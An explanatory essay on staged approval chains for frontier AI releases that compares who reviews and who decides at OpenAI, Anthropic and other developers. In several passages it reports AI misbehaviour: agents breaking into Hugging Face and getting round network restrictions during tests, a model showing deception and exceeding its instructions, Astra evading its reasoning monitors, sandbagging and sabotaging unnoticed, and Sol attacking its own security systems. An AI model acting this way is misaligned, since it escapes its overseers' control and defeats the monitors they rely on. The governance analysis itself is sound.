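# Intermediate reviewers and final decision makers in AI release decisions

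## What a staged approval chain is

A staged approval chain is a procedure in which a proposal goes through one or more reviewers before it reaches the person or body whose approval puts it into effect. Universities use such chains for research on human subjects, drug regulators for new medicines, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems for decisions about whether to release a model. At each stage, someone may stop the proposal, ask for changes, give an opinion, or decide how much of the evidence to pass on to the next stage.

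Suppose a company has finished training a new language model. The product team wants to offer it to the public in three weeks and writes a proposal specifying which customers get access, through which products, and with which protections. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes deployment decision protocols, the rules companies follow for releasing models, as settling whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. A group of safety staff receives the proposal and test results, finds that the model gives too much help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, and asks for stronger protections. The product team adds them. The safety group tests the model again and writes to the chief executive recommending release. The chief executive reads a summary, asks a question or two, and approves. The chief executive then informs the board of directors, which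 lets the decision stand.

The safety group in this story is an *intermediate reviewer*, a person or body that examines a proposal before the final decision maker does. The chief executive is the *final decision maker*, the person or body whose approval lets the release go ahead. The final decision maker need not be the highest-ranking body. The board outranks the chief executive and could reverse the decision, but the release can go ahead without its consent. If the company's rules required a board vote before launch, the board would be the final decision maker and the chief executive would be another intermediate reviewer.

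The example roughly follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks. Under that framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Constantin (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way.

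### The evidence under review

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, including what harm it could help somebody cause. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset warning levels, then does slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, when the automated results need checking. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Even so, the company treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out after release.

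A *safeguard* is a measure that keeps a dangerous capability from turning into harm. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests, run software that detects and blocks misuse, or restrict who gets access. Reviewers have to look at capabilities and safeguards together, because a company may release a very capable model if it trusts the safeguards. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it released a model with stronger safeguards. *Path to Astra* rated that model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had given a model that rating, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

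A *system card* is a company's published account of a model's tests, safeguards and known faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), deception of users, and evaluations by outside bodies. The card usually comes out with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, the day the model was publicly released, so outsiders could read it only after the release decision had been made. Reviewers inside the company work from earlier documents, which at OpenAI are a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report.

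### Four powers a reviewer may hold

Two bodies that sit between a product team and a chief executive can have little else in common. They differ in which of four powers they hold, and a single body can hold several.

**Stopping a proposal.** A reviewer holds a *binding veto* if they can stop a proposal and no superior may override them. US research ethics boards have this power over most federally covered research on people. If a safety officer can halt a launch on Monday and the chief executive can restart it on Tuesday, the officer has a useful power to delay but not a binding veto. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of control over AI on this difference. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every laboratory who can stop a system, and specify: "Not recommend stopping. Not request a delay." They also want proof that the power works, and regard one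 that nobody has used or tested as only a claim. Their cautionary example is the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

**Sending it back.** A reviewer may return a proposal for changes or for more evidence. One example is the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation got access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the external filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, though variants with the full set of protections refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request even without the filters. SecureBio delivered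 its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. Its findings led OpenAI to change the model even though SecureBio was an outside tester, and at most laboratories, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

In an *advisory review*, the reviewer gives a recommendation that the final decision maker may reject. A superior's decision against the recommendation is an *override*. The outside panels that vote on new medicines for the US Food and Drug Administration are advisory, and so is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the SAG's recommendations range from approving a deployment to requesting further evaluation or stronger protections. If a decision had to wait for an advisory body's advice, that body could block a launch by never finishing its review,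 which would give it something close to a veto. OpenAI prevents this by allowing its leadership to decide without the SAG's participation, and its framework denies the group any ability to "filibuster".

Advice still has some value. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on the power to stop, but they also argue that the most informative measure of control is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anybody needed to stop anything. An advisory body can do well on that measure, but only if its superior listens, and it has no remedy when the superior does not.

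A reviewer with no formal authority over the outcome can still choose which evidence reaches the final decision maker. This power seldom appears on an organisation chart. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a two-stage design for models that a company uses internally, before or without a public release. A team of staff examines the model and writes a report, and a separate, higher board makes the final decision based on it. The board holds all the formal authority, but the team decides which test results go in the report, which go in an appendix and which it leaves out. People above the reviewers can hold the same power. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the company's leadership briefs the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee learns about leadership's decisions from the people who made them.

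A superior can weaken this power by finding another source. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

An outcome alone does not show which of these powers produced it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. This result could have come from a safety group with a veto, an adviser whom the chief executive believed, or a chief executive acting alone. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that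 OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model while working on the failings. The decision therefore stopped GPT-6.1 but was closer to sending the underlying model back.

### Why a veto works in one direction

A body that can stop a proposal but cannot approve it alone can only make release harder. The table shows the outcome for every combination of opinions under a veto and two other arrangements.

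| Reviewer's power | Both in favour | Only the reviewer in favour | Only the final decision maker in favour | Both against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding veto | Release | No release | No release | No release |
| Advisory review | Release | No release | Release, by override | No release |
| Sole authority over routine cases (routine proposal) | Release | Release | No release | No release |

Let F be the set of proposals that the final decision maker would approve, and R the set that the reviewer would approve. If the reviewer has a binding veto, the company releases only proposals in both sets, F ∩ R. This intersection contains nothing outside F, so a reviewer who is enthusiastic about a model that the chief executive would reject cannot get it released.

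Rosenbacke and colleagues illustrate the principle with a rocket launch, where the controllers ask each station in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket, even if the other stations disagree. A rule that requires two bodies to agree works the same way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes an example from a version of Anthropic's safety policy that the company has since revised. If a decision to go ahead rested partly on a comparison with the risks that other developers already pose, both the board and the trust had to approve the risk report behind it.

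In another arrangement, the reviewer may approve routine proposals alone and must send the rest to the chief executive. The reviewer is then the final decision maker on routine proposals, and the chief executive's opinion of them no longer matters. Suppose the chief executive would approve seven of ten proposals. A reviewer with a veto who objects to two of the seven reduces the number of releases to five. If the reviewer instead has sole authority over routine proposals, the reviewer can release two routine ones that the chief executive would have refused. If the reviewer also approves the routine proposals among the original seven, and the chief executive approves the rest of the seven, the company releases nine models instead of five, although nobody's opinion has changed. The number of releases therefore depends heavily on who decides which proposals count as routine.

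A veto can only block a release, so the only error it can introduce is a *false rejection*, which means stopping a release that should have gone ahead. It can prevent a *false approval*, which means approving a release that should have been stopped, but it cannot overturn a chief executive's wrongful refusal to release a good model.

Adding a reviewer with a veto never makes release easier if everyone else behaves as they would have without the reviewer, but they may not. A chief executive who knows that a capable group has already checked the model may read the file less carefully and approve a release that a closer reading would have led them to reject. After a veto, a product team may also fix the model and resubmit a version that deserves approval, which adds a release that the original proposal would never have earned. The veto itself can only block releases, but the way people in the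 chain respond to it can also add them.

### Why have stages at all

The most obvious reason for staging approval is expertise. A reviewer has to understand laboratory work to judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI has domain experts write its tests for this risk, which cover five steps from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, including topics such as troubleshooting a laboratory process. Few chief executives could assess a model's answers to these tests.

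The final decision makers would not have time to read all the material either. The chapter on the most severe risks in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra begins on page 71, and the card is only the published account of one model. The company dated that card 3 September 2026, planned GPT-6.1 for October, and released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, which made three candidate flagships in under three months. Somebody has to shorten the material enough for a chief executive to read it between other decisions.

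Independence from the product team is a separate reason for having reviewers, and it would apply even if the product team had all the expertise and time it needed. People who have spent months on a launch want it to happen, and customers can add to the pressure. Jackson noted that when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 just before its annual developer event, users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. A reviewer is supposed to be free of that pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks the software that astronauts' lives depend on. By that standard, a safety group that reports to whoever controls the launch date is not independent, however skilled its members are.

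These reasons for having reviewers also create problems. A chief executive who relies on a summary because the full evidence is too long and too technical may not know what the summary leaves out, or whether the missing part would have changed the decision. This can matter even when nobody is hiding anything. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, when OpenAI's agents got round network restrictions during internal evaluations in 2026, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

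Another risk is *capture*, in which reviewers come to serve the interests of those they review or of another interested party. Capture may be more likely if the person who appoints, pays and can replace the reviewers wants the launch.

When a released model does harm, it can be unclear who is responsible. The safety group can say that it only gave advice, the chief executive that the experts raised no objection, and the board that it acted on what it was told. Setting up a committee does not settle who is responsible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the technology company G42 a score of 90 percent for having a management-level risk committee, made up of four senior officers who review safety protocols and risk assessments, but zero for naming a person who owns each key risk.

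## Who reviews and who decides at frontier AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their procedures for approving their most capable models, and executives make the decision at both companies. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides alone after taking advice, while Anthropic's chief executive decides jointly with a safety officer. Both companies' boards can step in, but releases ordinarily go ahead without waiting for them.

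### OpenAI's two reports

To start a model's review at OpenAI, staff run automated tests, compile the results in a Capabilities Report with any context needed to interpret them, and submit the report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG then judges whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping people with basic training make a known biological weapon. A model with "Critical" capability, such as GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI uses the framework only for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

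The SAG considers both the test scores and how sound the tests were, and it can ask for slower work by human experts before reaching a judgment. If it concludes that the model stayed below both thresholds, it can recommend no further action.

When a model has crossed a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report. It pairs each way the harm could occur with the measures meant to prevent it, gives evidence of how well they work, estimates the remaining risk and notes any limits to the information. The SAG reads it alongside the Capabilities Report and considers what other companies' models already make possible.

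The SAG's options do not include recommending outright against release. It can find the safeguards insufficient, but under the framework it should then suggest what would be sufficient and keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A member who thought no available safeguard was good enough would have to express that view through a procedure designed for sending proposals back for revision.

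The SAG makes two earlier decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it settles doubts about whether the framework covers a release. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. The SAG must give leadership its reasons along with its recommendation, but it does not have to report how its members divided. The chief executive therefore might not learn whether a recommendation to release was unanimous or was the chair's view against most of the group.

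### Deciding without the advisers

All of the SAG's recommendations go to the chief executive or a delegate, whom the framework calls OpenAI Leadership. Appendix B, which sets out who decides what, also makes leadership responsible for accepting any remaining risk. It does not limit who the delegate may be, so the chief executive could hand the decision to an executive who also runs the product.

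In the same document, OpenAI promises not to release a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The SAG assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, but leadership may reject its assessment. A chief executive who disagrees with the group can therefore approve the release and still maintain that the company kept its promise, because the chief executive has the final say on what is sufficient.

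The "filibuster" clause goes further by letting leadership decide without the SAG. Its wording is broader than it needs to be to prevent endless delay, because it doesn't require that the SAG has had the reports for a set number of days or that the matter is urgent. The framework has a separate fast track for the SAG to review dangers that develop quickly. Leadership also doesn't have to record why it decided without the SAG.

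There is a reasonable case for some clause of this kind, given the risk of delay and the chance that a chief executive may need to pull a dangerous model within the hour. However, a deadline and an exception for decisions that restrict a model would have dealt with both problems.

When a chief executive overrides the SAG, board members can compare the group's written recommendation with the decision. OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. If leadership acts without the SAG, there may be no recommendation to compare. As written, the clause allows the chief executive to avoid an awkward recommendation by acting before the SAG makes one.

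The SAG also reviews proposed changes to the framework, and its recommendation follows the same route to the chief executive or delegate. Unless the board intervenes, that person can approve changes to Appendix B, which defines their own powers.

### What OpenAI's board committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees this procedure. Under Appendix B, it has "visibility into processes" and may review decisions and require reports and information from leadership. The same appendix gives the board the power to reverse a decision or order a different course of action. OpenAI sets no deadline for telling the committee about a proposed release. Reversing a decision after launch would mean withdrawing a model that customers already use, and it could not undo harm already done with the model.

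OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware give the committee a stronger power. It can require safety measures, up to and including a halt to a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This power comes from conditions that the two states' attorneys general set in October 2025, when they allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI had announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns, and the agreements made that power a commitment to public officials.

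The agreements also differ from Appendix B on who can stop a launch. They let the committee itself order a halt, whereas the framework alone suggests that the committee reviews a decision and the board reverses it. The committee can therefore stop a launch that the chief executive wants, which the SAG cannot do.

The SSC can intervene in a release, but releases do not need its approval, so the model is released if the committee does nothing. The committee therefore has to learn of a problem early enough to act, and it normally hears about major releases from company leadership. It can demand reports, but this helps only if it knows which reports to ask for.

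OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the SSC belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It gives the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the models in the EU, oversight of the most serious risks for EU purposes. It also commits the company to keep a model off the market while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to document why the risk is acceptable and when that reasoning might no longer hold. It refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who approves a release.

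### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 strained this procedure more than any earlier launch. Before the release, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved the isolation of its training systems and expanded monitoring.

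On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin reported the planned rewrite of the framework the same day, and put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. If one did reach that level, OpenAI's rule was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

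By OpenAI's account, it only partly halted work in August. After the two-week pause, it resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but kept larger reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) paused for future versions of Astra. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold.

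Whether this followed the rule depends on facts the announcement leaves out. OpenAI could argue that it had not formally reached a Critical finding before 28 August, or that the new requirements were the Critical standard the framework called for. According to the announcement, safeguards at this level must robustly prevent attackers from misusing the model and quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. The announcement does not give the date of the formal finding or name who approved the restart.

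The evidence for the finding came from tests run in the sequence the framework lays down. Astra first scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model OpenAI used for comparison, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it again turned unknown flaws into working attacks.

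OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. In tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. About one in twelve requests still got past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI also relied on software filters and limits on who could use the most advanced functions. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without the protections it has in normal use, tried this in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never tried it.

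Some of the evidence pointed the other way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, and Astra was better at keeping them out. It could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That is a fair point about how likely the behaviour is, but OpenAI was relying on the monitors as a second line of defence, and somebody had to decide that this weakness in them was acceptable.

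Appendix B gives that decision to the chief executive or a delegate, on the SAG's advice. The only statement about it in OpenAI's announcement of 1 September is "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That wording comes from the framework, where it describes the SAG's judgement before leadership decides. The "we" could refer to the SAG's recommendation, the chief executive's decision, or both. On the same day, OpenAI wrote that it was still running a new wave of attack tests. Two days later, it reported that it had run new rounds and released the model. An outsider cannot tell whether a bad result in those two days would have stopped the launch, or who would have stopped it.

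The two September announcements describe what OpenAI tested and what it concluded, but neither mentions the SAG, the SSC or the US government. Readers therefore cannot tell from them what the SAG recommended, who made the final decision, whether the SSC considered using its power to halt the release, or whether any government agency tested the model or was consulted. The framework gives government no vote on a release, although OpenAI may draw on official advice when it assesses a risk. The announcements are compatible with an ordinary approval on the SAG's advice, an override, or a decision made under the filibuster clause.

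The framework's disclosure rules allow this omission. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major release decisions, but only employees may ask to see the SAG's recommendation.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which carries out the first stage of review. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. If the newspaper was right, the company broke up the staff who assessed catastrophic risks only weeks before it announced its first Critical model.

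OpenAI judged Astra in September by conditions that match the April 2025 text of its framework almost word for word, and neither announcement mentions a rewritten framework or any change in who decides. The company did describe one new barrier. Before its own staff may use a model, OpenAI now runs a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing and close monitoring among the protections for internal use. Such a test can stop a model without anyone having to persuade the chief executive, provided that nobody can waive the result.

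### Anthropic's two officers

Anthropic once used the same pair of reports, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its reports paralleled Anthropic's. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around a single Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as the newest version on 2 December.

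Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), subject experts assess the risks and draft a report. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the drafters may use their comments to improve the report. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and approve any development or release plans that depend on it.

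No body in this procedure turns the evidence into one recommendation, as the SAG does. Critics inside the company can comment on the report but cannot stop it. After approving the report, the chief executive and the RSO must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), along with their decision and the internal comments, including any objections. At least 200 employees receive the report without redactions.

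The order changes when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors' models already create most of the same danger. Under version 3.4, the board and the LTBT must both approve the report only if that argument plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead. If it plays a smaller part, the report must still include the comparison with competitors, but the chief executive and the RSO can approve it by themselves. The policy does not name anyone to judge when the role becomes major. Presumably those two officers consider the question first, and they would have to conclude that their own approval was not enough.

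The policy also has no rule for resolving a disagreement between those two, such as a tiebreak or an appeal to the board. The most natural reading is that both must approve, so either can block, which gives the RSO a veto over the chief executive within this procedure. The wording supports this reading, because the approval clause uses "and". A different clause, on whether a published report leaves out too much, lets the RSO, the chief executive, the board "or" the LTBT make the finding. But the policy doesn't protect an RSO who refuses, or specify who appoints the RSO or who may remove them. If the chief executive can replace an RSO who refuses, the veto is much weaker than it appears.

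A more basic criticism is that the procedure has no mandatory approval step before each release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and says that these reports do not accompany each new model, so it can release a stronger model without waiting for the next report. If it judges the new model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate risk analysis when it deploys the model, but the rule does not require anyone to approve that analysis first.

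The RSO's duties include approving "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, which is the closest the policy comes to a mandatory checkpoint. An RSO who took this duty seriously could hold up any launch. But the policy does not define which decisions are relevant, and it requires no particular document or test before the RSO signs. OpenAI's procedure is stricter here because it requires the automated tests and a report for every model within its scope before release, though the reviewers who read the report can only advise.

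Anthropic says it chose the longer cycle for the sake of quality. In 2024 it relaxed an earlier timetable after finding that testing every three months pushed teams to evaluate frequently at the expense of thoroughness. In July 2026 it gave a similar reason for letting a Risk Report describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Quality is a good reason not to write a full report for every model, but it does not explain why the RSO could not sign a short, documented approval for each launch, based on the latest full report and whatever has changed since.

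The earlier policy had a firmer barrier in principle. As GovAI recounts, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset at the move away from hard commitments. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The old barrier was therefore weaker than it seemed to people who thought the company could not change it. Still, a company has to rewrite a published rule in public before breaking it, a step that isn't required when two officers make a judgement.

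When tests don't give a clear answer, a release decision depends more on who interprets them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Outside reviewers usually receive Anthropic's report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, which is too late to affect their decision. When there is an external review, Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. The company hopes to have the reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this. An outside party also checks each year whether Anthropic followed its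 own procedure, but not whether its decisions were right.

Some review happens outside this cycle. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review done before the company deploys a model internally, and another in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the risk assessment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees. They could see a problem while a model is still in testing, without waiting months for a report.

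Anthropic's leadership can also stop releases that its written rules would allow. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy allows for such a pause, which goes beyond its specific commitments. It has no special procedure for ending one, so the chief executive and the RSO would approve the plans for the next release under the ordinary rule.

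The board has more control over the rules themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT, so the two officers cannot widen their own powers without the board's agreement. OpenAI's leadership, by contrast, can change its framework unless the board steps in.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Three other large developers published frameworks in February 2025, and all three kept the final decision inside the company. Google DeepMind's framework required a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, for any model that reached one of its danger levels. A corporate governance body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. Google did not specify which body, and it has since revised the framework. At Microsoft, reviewers gave their assessment and a recommendation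 to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, who made the final decision or delegated it. At Meta, research and product teams assessed the remaining risk, with help from reviewers in other fields where needed. A leadership team then approved the model, asked for more testing or required further protections.

Google's procedure comes closest to a gate, because a release could not go ahead until a body had approved a specific document. How much that protects the public depends on who sits on the body and whether senior executives can overrule it. The table compares these arrangements with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

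| Reviewer | Power | Appointing authority | Final decision maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: SAG | Advisory; leadership may decide without it | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive or delegate |
| OpenAI: SSC | Can halt a release, but its approval is not needed | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Chief executive or delegate, unless the SSC or board intervenes |
| Anthropic: staff critics | Comment on the draft Risk Report | Not specified | Chief executive and RSO |
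| Anthropic: RSO | Shares final approval; no rule for disagreement | Not specified in the policy | Chief executive and RSO |
| Anthropic: board and LTBT | Informed afterwards; both must approve if comparison with competitors plays a major role | The LTBT elects most of the board; the policy does not cover the choice of trustees | Chief executive and RSO, or the board and LTBT in the exceptional case |
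| Google DeepMind (February 2025): staff who prepare the safety case | Supply the argument for release | Not specified | A corporate governance body |
| Microsoft (February 2025): internal reviewers | Advisory | Not specified | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates |
| Meta (February 2025): product, research and other reviewers | Advisory | Not specified | A leadership team |

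## Which releases enter review at all

A reviewer can stop only the proposals that people submit for review. Let F again be the proposals that the final decision maker would approve, R those that the reviewer would approve, and S those that people submit to the reviewer. Under a binding veto, the company releases every proposal in F that is either in R or outside S, which is F ∩ (R ∪ Sᶜ). If people submit everything, this shrinks to F ∩ R, as before. If they submit nothing, the company releases all of F and the veto has no effect. If a reviewer would catch every dangerous model but receives only four out of five of them, the company still releases any of the remaining fifth that the final decision maker approves, however strong the reviewer's powers are.

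### What triggers a review at OpenAI

OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risk. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that the company plans to release externally
- any agentic system (one that acts on its own over many steps) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only staff will use
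- a change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights, if the change makes the old reports no longer reasonably applicable
- a minor update, or a smaller model trained from a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly more capable

A new flagship model is unlikely to escape review, but a minor update might, because a team has to test an update to discover that it is unexpectedly capable. By default, OpenAI's framework requires no extra safety measures for a model derived from one below the High threshold unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. This avoids a lot of unnecessary work, since most such models are weaker or cheaper copies. But a team that assumes an update is harmless and doesn't test it won't find any reason for concern. The framework also has no rule for adding up a series of small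 updates that are each too minor to trigger a review.

Whether a release is reviewed also depends on the type of harm it could cause. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list, preferring to handle it through usage policies and misuse investigations, so a model whose main danger was political manipulation would not reach the SAG on that ground. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework does include manipulation. It also covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, but its application depends on legal thresholds for the computing power used in training, so a release can fall under only one of the two documents.

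When it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final decision instead of advising. This is sensible because the people who want to launch don't decide whether the framework applies. However, the framework does not assign anyone to look for unclear cases. A product manager who feels sure that a new feature is outside the rules would see no reason to refer it to the SAG. Any employee may report a suspected violation, which helps if someone outside the product team hears about the launch in time.

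### Automated tests as a second gate

A model that enters review may still not be examined closely. The preset warning levels in OpenAI's automated tests do not bind the SAG, but they largely determine which models get a "deep dive", OpenAI's name for the slower and more expensive study by experts. A low score is the usual reason for skipping one.

Missing a dangerous model at this gate is much worse than flagging a harmless one. A harmless model with a high score wastes some experts' time, but their deeper study should correct the mistake, whereas a dangerous model with a low score may never get the study that would have exposed it. The preset scores should therefore be low enough that a dangerous model would rarely stay under them, even if this causes many false alarms. OpenAI tends to be cautious in this way. It has treated some models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence that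 they had, because it could not rule that out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) used the same standard to announce that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level.

A low preset score does not help if the tests measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. After giving some staff access, the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. A model can also do worse in tests than in real use, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging". The company plans to find ways around this behaviour or to assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

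### Danger before anyone proposes a release

A rule that starts review only when a team wants to ship cannot catch harm during training or testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no launch was awaiting approval. The Preparedness Framework does allow for earlier review, but this depends on someone making a forecast. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI will choose a point in training at which to assess it.

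Until August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it judged the riskiest. It did not monitor some other runs in which models used tools. It then replaced its judgement of risk with a simpler rule, which required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the rule covered every use with tools.

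The new system also made pausing the default when people are unsure. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By contrast, a product manager who is certain about a new feature can launch it without anyone checking that judgment.

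OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them. If OpenAI adopts the rule, a model will get its first review long before a product team writes a proposal.

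### Three disputes over the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Three disputes about the board, all concerning versions of GPT-4, show how a release can bypass a review panel without anyone overruling the panel. Much of the public evidence comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which began in federal court in Oakland in April 2026.

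Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's summary of her evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, had told The New York Times the same thing in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that they had included an early version and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

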